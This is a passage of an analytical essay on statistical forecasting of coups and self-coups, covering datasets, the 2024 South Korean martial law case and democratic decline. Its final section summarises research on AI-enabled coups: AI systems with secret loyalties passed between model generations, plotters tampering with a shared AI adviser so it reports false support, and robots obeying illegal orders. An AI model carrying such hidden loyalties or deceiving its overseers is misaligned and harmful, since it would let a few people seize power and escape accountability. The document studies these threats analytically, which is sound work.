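People can use information that nobody has put into a dataset, and large groups of them forecast many political questions well. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed 694,442 forecasts from 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions in the Good Judgment Project, an American forecasting tournament. The best method averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and frequent updates, then moved the result away from 50 percent. Its AUC-ROC was 0.985. Neither machine learning method Martin tried did better.

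This score is not comparable with the 0.839 for leadership changes. Many of the forecasts were made shortly before a question closed, when the answer was often fairly clear. The questions also covered all kinds of events, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership.

The adjustment could even do harm with coups. It replaces an average forecast p with

p^1.5 / [p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5]

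This adjustment raises a forecast of 80 percent to 89 percent, which corrects for crowds being too cautious. It also lowers a forecast of 5 percent to 1.2 percent. If the crowd's 5 percent was well calibrated, the adjusted forecast would leave out most of the risk.

Hybrid systems give human forecasters access to statistical forecasts, then combine the human and statistical forecasts. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, including Beger and Michael Ward, tested one on 398 questions in 2019 (*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, 2023). They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The hybrid system scored 0.3065, about 10 percent better than the 0.3398 scored by a separate group without machine forecasts.

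Most of that gain came from having more people and averaging their forecasts better. Adding machine forecasts to the final average accounted for only about 3 percent of it, although some participants had already seen machine forecasts when they made their own. The machine forecasts did best on questions with a long numerical record, such as the price of petrol in Kenya. The models either covered very few cases or performed poorly on other questions, such as whether a leader would resign, and questions about coups are of this second kind.

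A forecaster who always predicts "no coup" also gets a misleadingly good Brier score, just as they get a misleadingly high percentage of correct answers. Neither Martin nor Benjamin and colleagues report a separate score for coups. The RAND question about Africa in 2025 was directly about a coup, but it was only one question.

Language models could read far more local news than any analyst, but they are hard to test fairly on past events because they may already have read what happened. For this reason, *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* includes versions of its dataset with the names of countries and people shuffled. Shuffling makes it harder for a model to recall the answer, but it also removes knowledge that a forecaster should use, such as Thailand's history of coups. The cleanest comparison would have people, language models and statistical models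 answer the same questions about future coups. With about three coup attempts a year, a clear result would take several years.

### Why a few weeks' warning is so hard

The monthly base rate for coup attempts is about 0.2 percent. For an alarm to be right half the time, the warning sign has to be about 500 times as common before a coup attempt as in an ordinary month. For a one-week warning, the ratio has to be more than 2,000. Protests and angry speeches are too common in ordinary times to reach either ratio.

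Plotters also try to hide their plans, because a coup depends on surprise and officers who talk to journalists beforehand risk arrest. Protest movements have to attract attention to grow, so news reports can follow their progress. News-based models should therefore predict leaders' falls to protests better than falls to coups, but Beger and colleagues did not score the two separately.

A private decision can trigger a coup. In July 2023 Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, and its commander, Abdourahamane Tchiani, took power. Bazoum had reportedly been about to dismiss him. The IMF's annual model had already ranked Niger high, so the country was known to be vulnerable. But if those reports are right, the date depended on a personnel decision that only a few people knew about, which makes the timing close to random for an outside forecaster. Niger's poverty, insurgency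 and history of coups would have been the same if Bazoum had acted a month earlier or dropped the idea.

Reporting surges once a coup begins, so a model that uses news counts from the same month will seem far more accurate than it is. Lagging the predictors fixes this, as it does in annual models. For Thailand's coup of 22 May 2014, that means using April's counts and ignoring the three weeks before the coup. Daily data would let the model use those weeks, but each story would need an exact publication time.

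Later text can get into earlier data in less obvious ways. After a coup, journalists write about the tensions that led up to it. If a coder files those tensions under the dates they occurred, the data will contain warning signs that nobody could have read at the time. New sources can also fill in past months, as when ACLED completed its historical coverage from a partner in Myanmar. A language model coding old news stories may classify a general's ambiguous remark as a threat because its training data included the general's later takeover. To rule out these problems, researchers need copies of the news and event files saved before the coup, and a coding model trained only on text from before the coup.

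## Do coup models miss leaders who seize power from within office?

Yes, coup models miss these leaders because the lists of coups used to train them leave such cases out. When Kais Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament in July 2021, it didn't count as a coup attempt under the standard definition, because nobody tried to unseat him. Several newer datasets do list self-coups, but models that forecast them are at an early stage. Slower takeovers are even harder to forecast, because researchers first have to decide when one has happened.

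### What a model learns from a missing event

Powell and Thyne count only attempts to remove the sitting executive as coups. In 1962, Khaled el-Azm became prime minister of Syria through a legal confidence vote, then dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. They excluded this case because the leader himself was responsible. Their rule is sensible for studying how leaders lose power, but it means that a low coup risk doesn't show that a country's democracy is secure.

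In the training data, a year with a self-coup but no coup attempt gets a zero, the same as a year with neither. Suppose courts and parliament can block the president in 1,000 country-years, and the president dominates both in another 1,000. The first group has 20 coup attempts and 5 self-coups, and the second has 5 coup attempts and 20 self-coups, all in different country-years. The risk of an illegal seizure of power is 2.5 percent in both groups. A model trained on coups alone will estimate 2 percent for the first and 0.5 percent for the second, so the countries with dominant presidents will look four times as safe.

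Leaving out self-coups can also distort later forecasts. Many coup models use the time since the last coup as a predictor, and a self-coup doesn't restart that count. Other predictors may change, since a country's democracy score usually falls after its leader closes parliament, but that is too late to warn of the self-coup.

The events these models miss are significant. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* compares democracy scores after coups and after "autocoups", its term for leaders staying in office beyond their constitutional term. Scores fell sharply after coups but typically recovered within two years, whereas they were still depressed two years after autocoups. Part of the difference may be that many coups happen in countries that are already autocratic, where scores have little further to fall.

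### Lists of self-coups

The largest list of self-coups is in Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024), which uses eight existing datasets and original research to verify 147 cases between 1950 and 2022. Powell and Thyne list about 490 coup attempts for roughly the same period, so a forecaster who ignores self-coups misses nearly a quarter of the combined total. Goldsmith found that the existing sources disagreed even about where and when self-coups took place.

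*Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts only 83 cases from 1945 to 2023, mainly because its definition requires the leader to prolong his or her time in office. A president who shuts parliament mid-term without changing the election date may not qualify. An earlier draft of the dissertation had 110 cases up to 2024. One extra year cannot account for 27 cases, so most of the difference must come from changes in definition or coding.

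In Asia Times, John Chin and Joe Wright, who helped create Colpus, reported 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. A third came in the decade before December 2024, about 1.5 a year. Over half targeted the courts or the legislature, and around 40 percent aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office.

Colpus leaves out power grabs that follow constitutional procedure, such as Evo Morales's court-approved removal of term limits in Bolivia in 2017. This keeps self-coups separate from executive aggrandizement, but it may also exclude some of the most thorough takeovers, because a leader who has already filled the courts with loyalists can have almost any step declared legal.

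Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, recoded some cases in the Cline Center's data and counted 31 self-coups. Under dictatorships, 18 of 21 attempts succeeded, compared with 2 of 7 by presidents in democracies and both attempts under parliamentary democracy.

| Source | Years | What counts | Self-coups | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | A rapid, illegal power grab by a sitting leader | 147 | – |
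| *Leadership Transitions and Survival* | 1945–2023 | Staying beyond the constitutional term | 83 | 64 (77%) |
| Chin and Wright | 1945–2024 | Illegal action by an elected leader to gain or keep power | 46 | Over 80% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | 1951–2021 | Coercing or closing another branch of government | 31 | 22 of 30, excluding monarchies |

The figures for dictatorships and presidential democracies come from the article, but they aren't fully consistent with the rest of it. The percentages it reports for each type of regime imply 33 cases in total, not 31. Its discussion of individual cases names three successes in democracies (Pakistan, Peru and Uruguay), but the totals imply four. With so few cases, classifying one differently can change a rate substantially. In 2020 President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador marched into the legislature with soldiers to demand approval of a loan, then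 backed down after a court ruling. Pion-Berlin and colleagues classify this as a failure. If they had classified it as a success, the success rate for presidents in democracies would have risen from 29 to 43 percent.

Chin and Wright's results also conflict with those from Colpus. Chin and Wright say that more than four in five attempts by elected leaders succeed, while Colpus has four successes in nine attempts under democracy. If the true rate were 80 percent, four or fewer successes in nine would happen only about 2 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two teams are probably counting different things. Colpus includes many cases of election interference and attacks on opposition parties, which a leader can carry out without confronting parliament directly. The success rate a forecaster uses for self-coups therefore depends on which list of cases they choose.

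Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that military backing separates self-coups that succeed from those that fail. In Peru in 1992, tanks surrounded the congress building and kept lawmakers out after President Alberto Fujimori dissolved the legislature. In Indonesia, the Gambia and Ecuador, the armed forces refused to back presidents who had declared states of emergency, and all three lost office. The order of events makes this pattern harder to interpret. Ecuador's congress had already voted to depose President Lucio Gutiérrez when the army withdrew its support in 2005, so officers may have been abandoning a president who was already losing.

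### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, citing a threat from "pro-North Korean anti-state forces". Chin and Wright thought his real aim was to stop the opposition from using its control of the National Assembly to block his agenda. Elite military units moved to occupy key institutions, according to the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA, 2025). All 190 members who reached the Assembly voted to end martial law, and it was over within hours.

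No live forecast from the main public coup series covered that month. CoupCast had not been relaunched, and Ward and Beger's list was for 2020. But both the IMF model and older research on democracies would have put South Korea among the safest countries. The IMF model estimates a lower risk for countries that have escaped poverty or gone decades without a coup. South Korea was rich, and Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* notes that there had been no coup attempts since the country became a democracy in 1987. The blogger Ben, in *South Korea*, made the same point about the older research, which held that democracies above a certain income or age were very unlikely to fail.

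Nobody tried to unseat Yoon, so the event doesn't meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, and a model trained on their data would be counted as correct if it predicted no coup attempt that year. Chin and Wright list the event as a failed self-coup. It also seems to fit the Cline Center's "auto-coup" category. It would be a doubtful case for *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, because Yoon was trying to gain power over parliament and had not openly extended his term.

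A self-coup model might have done better, since some warning signs were public. GIGA lists the opposition's landslide in the 2024 legislative election, investigations of Yoon's wife, deep polarization, and his politicization of the security services. Pion-Berlin and colleagues cite Gretchen Helmke's argument that self-coups become more likely when a president faces a hostile legislature and sees no prospect of a deal. Yoon's position matched this closely, but so does that of many presidents who never send in soldiers. A model would need data on how often the same conditions did not lead to a self-coup, and it would probably raise many false alarms.

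Other signs would be almost impossible to record in a country-year table. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that Yoon became taken with conspiracy theories about election fraud and came to see martial law as legitimate. Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister and a longtime confidant, recommended declaring it, according to a senior military official and impeachment filings cited by Reuters (2024). Chin and Wright found it very unusual that Yoon apparently acted without the support of his own party's leaders. A model built on the assumption that leaders choose their moment sensibly would probably have rated an attempt less likely.

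The vote to end martial law depended heavily on the soldiers, because it could not have passed if they had sealed the building, as the army did in Peru. It required a majority of the Assembly's 300 members, or 151. Of the 190 who voted, 18 belonged to Yoon's party. Their defection mattered politically, but the other 172 votes were enough to pass the measure.

It is less certain why they didn't. Within days, the analyst Duyeon Kim told Reuters that the soldiers had seemed unable to lock down the Assembly, and suggested that their commanders might have communicated poorly. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said lawmakers had time to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. That account fits delay better than outright refusal. Because the units deployed but acted passively, "military support" is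 hard to code as yes or no. Chin and Wright classify this as initial support and say that such support is helpful but not always decisive.

### Forecasting gradual decline

Some researchers avoid the question of what counts as a self-coup by forecasting its effect on the political system. Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019), in *Varieties of Forecasts*, predict "adverse regime transitions", which are substantial moves towards authoritarian rule in democracies or autocracies. They use data from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, which sorts the world's regimes into four steps, from closed autocracy through electoral autocracy and electoral democracy to liberal democracy. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* counts a transition whenever a country drops at least one step from one year to the next.

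The forecasts cover 169 countries and look two years ahead. Each country has about a 4 percent chance of a transition in any two-year period, which implies transitions in roughly seven countries. Morgan and colleagues combined several models and describe their accuracy in test forecasts as good, but their abstract gives no score. A score would be hard to compare with those for coups, because AUC-PR depends on how common the event is. Guessing would give an AUC-PR of 0.04 for these transitions, which is close to what Ward and Beger's 2020 method achieved for coup attempts, where that score is better than guessing.

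The forecasts on V-Dem's page covered 2022 and 2023, before South Korea's crisis. A second V-Dem tool, the Democratic Space Barometer, divides democracy into six areas and forecasts substantial changes in each. It can show which part of a political system is at risk, while the four-step scale shows only a drop in the country's overall category.

The closest successor is Djuve's 2025 conference paper, *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*. It presents monthly forecasts for coups, self-coups, popular uprisings and liberalization guided by the ruler, with a separate model for each. The data cover more than 230 years and over 2,000 regime changes. Djuve calls the models "high-performing", but the abstract again gives no score. Djuve also planned to publish forecasts for the following three years. Using separate models is the right structure for the problem, but their accuracy on self-coups remains to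 be shown.

All these forecasts need an event date, and a slow decline does not have one. In Hungary, a researcher could choose the 2010 election, the new constitution or the early retirement of judges, but none of these was a takeover by itself. If the researcher uses a democracy score instead, the date is when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose the score falls steadily from 0.59 to 0.49 over five years and the threshold is 0.50. The model is then trained to treat the fifth year as an event and the first four as safe, although the score fell by the same amount in each.

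Where a model draws the line for a transition greatly affects which declines it counts. V-Dem counted nearly a quarter of the world's countries as moving towards autocracy in 2025, about six times the 4 percent chance of a country dropping a step within two years. A model of transitions therefore records most declining countries as having no transition. A line also makes some forecasts too easy, because a country just above it can cross after a trivial change. The model may then look skilful mainly because it identifies borderline cases.

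A forecaster could predict the size of the change in a continuous score. This avoids having to set a cutoff, but it puts a slight worsening in Denmark and the closure of a parliament on the same scale. Another approach is to break the process into smaller events, as the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset* (2025) does. These events have dates that a forecaster can use, though someone still has to decide how many of them add up to a seizure of power.

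### The dispute over the United States

The coup model by students at the LSE gave the United States a low risk estimate and missed the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The students call this a limit on the model's scope more than a flaw, because the model uses structural conditions and cannot detect crises driven by political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms. This defence is only partly convincing, because they took their events from the Cline Center, which lists the attack, so their model should be judged on it. The same estimate would have counted as correct if they had used Powell and Thyne's list, which omits the attack.

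Researchers also disagree about what kind of event the Capitol attack was. Powell and colleagues object that the rioters wanted to keep the sitting president in office, which rules out an ordinary coup but not a self-coup. Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that it was a self-coup attempt because Donald Trump urged on supporters who used force to stop Congress certifying his defeat. They rely on his public statements and on arrested rioters who said they were following his instructions. Their argument is weakest on his intention, since they have to infer that he could have anticipated the violence. Chin and Wright don't need that inference, because they list a self-coup attempt on the basis that Trump pressed local officials and Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the result. Aurel Croissant, a political scientist quoted in OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), considers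 the Capitol attack and Yoon's decree essentially similar because both aimed to stop another branch of government from doing its constitutional job.

Crosscheck's *Did the CIA's Instability Model Put the US in the Highest-Risk Category* (2026) gave a "Mixed" rating to the claim that a CIA model puts the United States in its highest-risk category for civil war, coup or collapse. The United States did meet the model's highest-risk criteria in 2020, and the CIA funded the Political Instability Task Force, but academics did the scoring.

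Those criteria concern the type of regime, which is only one of the Task Force model's four predictors. The highest-risk type is a partial democracy split into hostile factions. The original data could not produce a complete score for 2020 because the discrimination series had ended years earlier. "Highest risk" also sounds more alarming than it should, since only about one in nine of the highest-scoring cases in the Task Force's own test had an outbreak of instability.

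People who think the coup models are too reassuring have better evidence from direct measurements of democracy. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* describes executive aggrandizement in the United States as the fastest in modern history, although it finds elections largely unaffected so far. Crosscheck gave a "Mostly True" rating to a claim that the country's democratic standing had fallen to 51st in the world, below every other G7 member. V-Dem's ratings depend heavily on expert judgement, which sceptics can dispute, and they describe what has already happened, not the probability of a future seizure of power.

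The low coup risks that Ulfelder and Ward and Beger estimated for the United States are compatible with a high risk of aggrandizement, because they cover a different event in different years. It would be a mistake to treat them as evidence that American democracy was safe, or to treat a sharp fall in a democracy score as evidence that the army was about to act.

### Do self-coups need their own model?

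The evidence favours modelling self-coups separately from ordinary coups, because some conditions seem to raise the risk of one while lowering the risk of the other. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that self-coups are most likely in presidential democracies and in regimes built around one person, while ordinary coups have been more common under military rule. Goldsmith also finds that economic aid was associated with a lower chance of competitive elections after self-coups, unlike after ordinary coups.

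The army's political power may also have opposite effects on coups and self-coups. Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, argues that powerful, politicized armies tend to stage their own coups, whereas weaker, apolitical ones tend to help presidents carry out self-coups. A neglected army has more to gain from a president's favours, and officers trained to obey civilians may see refusal as political interference. Before his self-coup in Tunisia, Saied had promoted senior officers and given the long-marginalized army a ministry. Politicized armies in Guatemala, Indonesia and Brazil refused to back their presidents. If Grewal is right, military influence in government, the strongest predictor of coups in the LSE project, could make self-coups less likely to succeed. The argument relies mainly on selected cases, though, and still needs to be tested across many countries.

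One way to handle this is a single model with three outcomes: no event, a coup attempt or a self-coup. In a multinomial logistic regression, the risks are

p(coup) = e^(z_c) / (1 + e^(z_c) + e^(z_s))

p(self-coup) = e^(z_s) / (1 + e^(z_c) + e^(z_s))

Here z_c and z_s are weighted sums of the same predictors, each with its own weights. A dominant president can then lower the first risk and raise the second, which a model with one combined outcome would hide. In the invented example, the combined model would give both groups a risk of 2.5 percent, so the president's strength would appear to have no effect.

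The risks of a coup and a self-coup are also connected. In 2010 soldiers in Niger overthrew President Mamadou Tandja after he had dissolved a court and held a referendum to stay in power. Haiti's army removed Dumarsais Estimé in 1950 after his self-coup failed. Coup models should therefore include a recent self-coup as a predictor, and a forecaster who assumes the two risks are independent will get the combined risk wrong.

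Splitting the outcomes leaves fewer events to learn from. Goldsmith's 147 self-coups are less than half the 306 coup attempts available to Ward and Beger, and Colpus has only 46 self-coups by elected leaders. With 46 events, a model with five predictors has about nine events per coefficient. Djuve's longer history would add events, but data on nineteenth-century monarchs who dismissed parliaments may not help much in predicting what presidents do today.

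A fair test would be to train one model on coups alone and another on both coups and self-coups, then compare how highly each ranks later self-coups. Elected leaders attempt one or two self-coups a year, so a decade of forecasts would include about 15 cases, roughly as many as the recent tests of coup models have had.

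## Can records of past coups forecast seizures of power that use AI?

Records of past coups should help forecast seizures of power in which plotters or presidents use AI to do what others have done without it. They are a poor guide where AI replaces the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a seizure of power has always needed, because there are no past cases from which to estimate who would attempt this or how often it would work. Researchers could build the missing list of self-coups by going back through history. But almost no past seizures of power used AI, so forecasters have to start from arguments about what the technology would change.

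### Why AI might make coups easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the main argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. If AI could outperform top human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots able to replace soldiers, Davidson and his co-authors think it would raise the risk of a coup in three ways.

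One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Suppose an army buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, but nobody settles which takes priority. If the president later gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out. The president could have reached this point without a conspiracy, by making the ordinary-sounding demand that the armed forces obey their commander.

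AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the army or the government while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. If AI does most of the work of building new AI, one disloyal generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually to systems that the army buys. In 2025 the three researchers thought it would be very difficult to instill such a loyalty unnoticed, because the deception that developers could then train into AI was basic and easy to discover.

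The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few officials or executives have far better AI than everyone else. They could use it for political strategy or cyberattacks even if the army had no robots. The researchers expect access to become more concentrated as training costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research, and perhaps as governments centralize development.

### The step AI would remove

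Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* gives an influential account of why some coups succeed, based on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each officer wants to end up on the winning side and so tries to do what the others will do. Other scholars had treated coups as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections, which the more popular side wins. In Singh's account, plotters must convince officers that most of the army has already joined them, which he calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

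This can work even on officers who oppose the coup. Suppose an officer loses 10 points if he ends up on the losing side and 2 points if he betrays a government he supports. If he thinks the coup has a probability q of succeeding, he expects to lose 2 + 10(1 − q) points by joining it and 10q points by staying loyal. The expected loss from joining is smaller when q is above 0.6, so he will help to overthrow a government he prefers once he thinks the plotters have more than a 60 percent chance of success.

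This explains why plotters hurry to broadcasting stations, as the soldiers in Benin did in December 2025, and why most coups involve little fighting. But officers consider more than who is likely to win. In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, her review of the book for The Strategy Bridge, Beth Rabinowitz points out that the Turkish plotters of 2016 captured the state broadcaster and still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messages reaching the army until loyal mid-level officers arrested them. In the example above, an officer who would lose 10 points or more through betrayal will never join, whatever he hears on the radio.

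If robots obey one person, that person can simply give an order, without changing anybody's expectations or overcoming anybody's loyalty. AI would remove the need to do either, and it would not have to do so throughout the army. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson argued that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

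If most of the army is still human, a coup is still a coordination game, and plotters could use a few loyal drones to help make it look as if the coup has already succeeded. AI could also help plotters coordinate support without replacing any soldiers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters tamper with it so that it reports broad support for the coup.

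AI could also help a ruler keep power after a takeover. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so much of society refused to cooperate. Strikes and resignations would put less pressure on a ruler who could replace those workers with AI.

### Objections and replies

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Davidson that people defending a constitution could also use powerful AI if it were widely available. Davidson replied that the two sides may still be unequal, because a president who controls the army's robots decides what software they run. Opponents with equally good AI can get excellent advice from it, but they can't install it in the robots. Filan added that the president's position might look lawful, in which case the people resisting would appear to be the ones staging a coup.

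That reply is convincing for automated forces under a single command, but less so for exclusive access, which requires a long lead over competitors. Forethought acknowledges that over twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before, but expects the number to fall. Davidson also suggests a defence that depends on competition, in which one company's AI controls a military robot and another company's AI can shut the robot down.

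Armed force still needs people, even when machines do the fighting. Palladium's *War by Other Means*, a commentary on the war in Ukraine, notes that most drones there need a constant link to an operator, and predicts that people will move into maintenance and training as machines take over combat. Davidson himself doubts that one AI system could easily control an entire automated army, which would consist of hundreds of different systems. The usual reply is that a coup doesn't need an entire army. Forethought cites the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the 10 who carried out Ghana's coup in 1981. According to Vision of Humanity, one operator has controlled more than 200 autonomous drones in a demonstration.

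These precedents are weaker evidence than they seem. Sixty soldiers could take Dahomey because thousands of others stood aside. Two hundred drones would also need the rest of the army to stand aside, so their commander would still have to persuade human officers that resistance was hopeless. The reply becomes much stronger once most of the army is automated.

Davidson accepts that governments may also have introduced effective safeguards by the time hidden loyalties in AI systems become feasible. Armies already check equipment for foreign tampering, and the same checks might uncover a hidden loyalty. Automation could even make coups harder, since a robot trained to refuse illegal orders would not comply out of fear of ending up on the losing side. But someone would still have to decide which orders are illegal when a president and a supreme court disagree.

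Safeguards may not arrive in time. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that in the United States only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could withdraw it at any time. Legislatures often lack information about how armies and intelligence agencies use AI. A war scare could also push an army to deploy systems before testing them properly. Coup data cannot settle what is probably the most important disagreement here, which is whether institutions adapt faster than the technology spreads.

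The last objection is that much of the required technology was hypothetical when Forethought published its report. The three researchers say that all three dangers depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. In November of that year, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) found no sign that AI let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival. AI has improved quickly since then, so this finding isn't evidence about 2027. Some of the relevant abilities appeared earlier than others. The same paper cites a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 percent of the time, although changing a stranger's mind online is very different from winning over an army. Davidson expected skill in political strategy to come later, because developers have little feedback to train it with.

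*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from a concentration of power must also explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Forethought's explanation is most persuasive for an automated army, because few soldiers would be left to refuse orders. It is least persuasive for a coup by a company, which Davidson calls more speculative because it has so few historical precedents.

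### Three ways the old data can fail

Even someone who accepts the whole argument can't simply add AI to an existing coup model, because doing so raises three problems, and solving one does not solve the others.

The first is that countries may have values of a predictor that no country had in the past. Suppose a forecaster adds a variable a, the share of an army's fighting force that can operate without human soldiers, to a logistic regression:

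z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + cₐa

If a is zero in every past country-year, then cₐa is also zero, and every value of cₐ fits the data equally well. A random forest would ignore the variable, because it cannot split on a column whose values are all the same.

A little variation in past values of a barely helps. Suppose they run from 0 to 2 percent, and the model estimates that each extra percentage point adds 0.05 to z, with a margin of error of 0.10 either way. For a country at 40 percent, the central estimate multiplies the odds of a coup by about 7 compared with a country at 0 percent, but the margin of error runs from cutting the odds by 86 percent to multiplying them by about 400. A random forest would hide this uncertainty by giving the country the same estimate as one at 2 percent.

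A second problem arises if the relationship between a predictor and coups changes. A country's income or regime type may be well within the range of past data, but the old coefficient would now be wrong. This already happens without AI. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found that the Political Instability Task Force's model had become less accurate. Researchers could detect such a change only from new seizures of power, or from their absence where the model predicted some, not from more data on armies and AI companies.

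The outcome being forecast may also change, because some seizures of power that use AI would not meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt. A president who uses drones to close parliament is not unseating the leader. The head of an AI company who seizes power is not part of the state. Someone who gains control through AI systems with hidden loyalties may not act overtly until it is too late to stop them. A model could forecast every coup attempt on Powell and Thyne's list and miss all three cases. Adding self-coups to the training data would help with the president but not with the other two.

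### Which predictors would still work?

The answer depends on who is trying to take power. The table shows how the link between each predictor and the risk is most likely to change. These are judgements based on researchers' explanations for the old links, because there are no cases to test them on.

| Predictor of higher coup risk | Officers who use AI to assist a coup | Leader with automated forces | Head of an AI company |
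|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Persists | Weakens | Reverses |
| Regime between democracy and autocracy | Persists | Weakens, but weak checks still matter | Weakens |
| Earlier coups | Persists | Weakens | Weakens |
| Military influence in government | Persists | May reverse | Unclear |

Poverty seems to raise the risk of coups partly because poor governments have weak institutions and struggle to pay their soldiers. Robots don't need wages, but they cost money to buy, so rich countries can automate more of their armies. Cheap imported drones could narrow that gap, so for seizures of power by heads of state, the link between poverty and risk is more likely to weaken than to reverse. For seizures by companies, it should reverse, because the leading AI developers are in large, mostly rich economies where coup models predict little risk.

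Rising income could also become a misleading predictor of coup risk. Forethought compares AI revenue with oil revenue, which can make governments less accountable because they no longer depend on taxing their citizens. If taxes on AI companies have the same effect, a country's estimated coup risk will fall as its income rises, even though its citizens are losing leverage over the government.

Mature democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. That protection weakens as AI replaces soldiers. Courts, elections and a free press would still constrain leaders, so weak checks should still predict seizures of power. AI may change the risk most in the most autocratic countries, where coup models estimate a low risk. Davidson thinks leaders in countries such as China and Russia are especially well placed to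 use AI to take complete control, because they already have so much power. He adds that in China this might only cement the existing system, so a researcher would have to decide whether to count it as a seizure of power.

How well a country's past coups predict seizures of power that use AI depends on what causes the coup trap, the tendency of one coup to make another more likely. If officers try again because they remember that the last coup worked, past coups will become less predictive as machines replace officers. If past coups are mainly a sign of weak institutions, they will keep more of their predictive value.

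Military influence in government should continue to predict coups by officers, especially if they also command the automated systems. But influential generals may try to stop a president from replacing soldiers with robots, since the robots would make the generals dispensable. Military influence could then predict a lower risk of self-coups. Grewal's argument that weaker armies are more willing to help presidents supports the same prediction, though for a different reason.

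### What would three quiet years show?

Suppose that none of 190 countries has an AI-enabled seizure of power over three years. That gives 570 country-years without an event. If the true risk in each country-year is p and the country-years are independent, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)⁵⁷⁰. The highest value of p that is still consistent with the record, at the usual 95 percent level, solves

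(1 − p)⁵⁷⁰ = 0.05

The solution is close to 3/570, or about 0.5 percent, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Multiplying by 190 countries gives an upper limit of about one seizure of power a year worldwide. Ordinary coup attempts have recently occurred a little under three times a year, so three years without an AI-enabled seizure could not rule out that such seizures had become about a third as common as ordinary coup attempts.

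The worldwide limit is 3 divided by the number of years without a seizure, so adding more countries does not lower it. The limit would fall to one seizure a decade only after 30 such years.

A forecaster who wants a best estimate instead of a limit has to start from an assumption about p. One common choice in Bayesian statistics treats every value of p as equally likely beforehand. After 570 country-years without a seizure, this gives an estimate of 1/572, or one seizure somewhere in the world every three years. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.5/571, or one every six years. The choice of assumption alone changes the estimate by a factor of two.

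Even the upper limit is valid only if a seizure using AI was possible throughout those three years. If the necessary AI did not exist yet, 570 country-years without a seizure are not evidence about the risk once it does. If only five countries had the relevant systems, each for one year, the equation becomes (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, and the upper limit rises to 45 percent per country-year. If no country had them, the data are compatible with any risk from zero to 100 percent. Nobody knows how many country-years should count, because that depends on which capabilities a seizure would need.

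The known military uses of AI in this period do not provide the missing evidence. Forethought cites reports that the United States used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in its raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help with targeting in Iran. These were foreign operations by a state's own forces, so they were neither coups nor self-coups. They show that an army will use general-purpose AI in operations that involve force, but not that AI can replace the cooperation of the people who carry out those operations.

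The recent coups and attempts in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau, Benin and Niger all involved soldiers acting in person. It is harder to tell whether any of the plotters used AI to plan or to draft announcements, because the main coup lists don't record AI use. A researcher who wants to count AI-assisted coups will have to add it case by case, and distinguish minor help from cases where AI did work that would otherwise have needed many people.

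### Why the old data are still worth keeping

People would still have to decide to seize power, and their reasons may not change much. A president facing defeat or prosecution has a motive whether or not the army has robots. Weak courts make it easier to act on that motive, and a crisis provides a pretext. Forethought expects AI to increase the risk of conventional coups too, partly by causing job losses and the kind of political turmoil that already predicts coups.

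The first seizures of power that use AI may also closely resemble past coups. A colonel who uses AI to plan a coup still needs other officers to join, so a model based on past coups should rank that country about as well as before. If AI made such attempts slightly more likely everywhere, the model's probabilities would be too low, but its ranking of countries would hardly change.

One way to use the old data without relying on them too heavily is to estimate the conventional and new risks separately and then combine them:

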